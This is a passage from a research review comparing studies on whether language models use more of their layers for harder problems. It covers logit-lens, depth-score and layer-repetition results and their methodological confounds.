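| Items | 20 per level | Not stated | 100 per level; up to 30 for patching |
| Length | No control described | No control described | One more sentence per step |
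| Domain | Same dataset, but topics can vary | Changes with difficulty | Same |
| Format | Same within each dataset | Changes with difficulty | Same |
| Answer text | Several tokens; source not stated | Several tokens; source not stated | One token, predicted by the model |
| Measure | Effect of skipped layers on later tokens | Cosine similarity and two logit-lens thresholds | Logit lens and causal patching at single tokens |
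| Result | No increase with difficulty | Nearly constant | Limited adaptation; stronger after fine-tuning |

The choice of models can't fully explain the different results, because Llama 3.1 8B had a flat depth score in the first study but needed more layers for longer chains in the third.

Differences in how the studies controlled for subject and format could explain why Hu and colleagues found so little, since changes in either could have hidden an effect. Curth and colleagues also suspect that averaging over many tokens obscured the differences.

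The result also depends on the measure. Curth and colleagues applied two simpler measures to their own stories: the size of each layer's contribution and its cosine similarity to the residual stream. For models without fine-tuning, the results were mixed. In some middle and later layers, contributions were slightly larger for longer chains when averaged over the whole prompt, but not at the last token, where the model produces the answer. If these measures show no clear effect even in a controlled task, the lack of one across HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME24 is weak evidence that none exists. After fine-tuning, cosine similarity differed clearly between short and long chains, so it can detect a strong effect.

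The disagreement with Csordás and colleagues probably comes more from the difference in measures than from the controls, since MQuAKE and the family stories both vary the number of steps within one kind of task. The depth score measures what layers pass on to later tokens, whereas the logit lens measures the layer at which the answer becomes readable at the token that predicts it. Extra work in late layers at that token would make the answer readable only at a later layer, without changing the depth score. The tasks also differ in that MQuAKE requires the model to recall facts from training, while the family stories state every fact in the prompt.

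Computing both measures on the same stories would help separate these explanations. The depth score requires text after the separation point, so the researcher would have to place that point before the final phrase and measure the effect on the kinship word. If the score rises with chain length, the earlier flat results came from the answer text or the task. If it stays flat while the logit lens shows a delay, the two measures capture different things.

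*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) made a broader comparison and similarly found that the use of layers depends on the task, the measure and the model.

### Later studies

Studies published since then haven't settled the question, partly because many relate depth to something other than difficulty. For each token of a response, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, recorded the first layer at which the logit lens prediction is close to the model's final prediction. They computed the share of tokens for which this happens only in the last 15% of layers (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model).

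For each model and benchmark, they sorted the responses into five groups by this share and correlated the share with accuracy across the groups. The correlation averaged 0.69 and was positive in 30 of 32 combinations of model setting and benchmark. Since accuracy is lower on harder questions, this might suggest that responses to harder questions contain fewer late-settling tokens. HyperLens, in contrast, found that confidence rises later on harder datasets.

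Response length could explain part of the contrast. In the same data, longer responses tended to be less accurate, with an average correlation of −0.59. They may also contain a larger proportion of connecting words, which settle early in an example from the paper. Chen and colleagues sampled 25 responses per question, so comparing responses to the same question would show whether late-settling tokens predict success when difficulty is fixed.

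A clearer link with difficulty comes from models that predict categories for rows in a table of data. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) found that their predictions stabilise later, on average, on harder tasks. It corrects its difficulty measure for guessing:

$$D = 1 - \frac{a - 1/C}{1 - 1/C}$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $C$ the number of categories. An accuracy of 70% gives a difficulty of 0.60 with two categories but 0.33 with ten. This removes one effect of answer format that often distorts comparisons between language tasks. Within a task, predictions also changed more across layers for rows that closely resembled rows of another category. That comparison keeps the subject and format fixed, but the finding may not carry over to language models.

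Other researchers change how many layers a model can use and check whether its answers improve. *LEV* (2026) tests models that run the same layers repeatedly. With four passes instead of one, the model correctly answered a net 10 more of 72 standard questions (14%) and 19 more of 111 hard ones (17%). The easy questions had little room for improvement because the model solved nearly all of them after one pass. The benefit also varied by subject, with accuracy rising 19 percentage points on language understanding but not at all on two tasks that test taste.

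*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) searched for better sequences of a model's existing layers, skipping some and repeating others. With depth limited to 115% of normal, the best sequences raised accuracy by 34 to 49 percentage points on average, with gains at all five difficulty levels of a mathematics dataset. However, a question counts as solvable if any sequence gives the right answer, so trying many sequences gives the model many chances to be right by luck. A fairer test would choose the sequence on one set of questions and measure accuracy on another.
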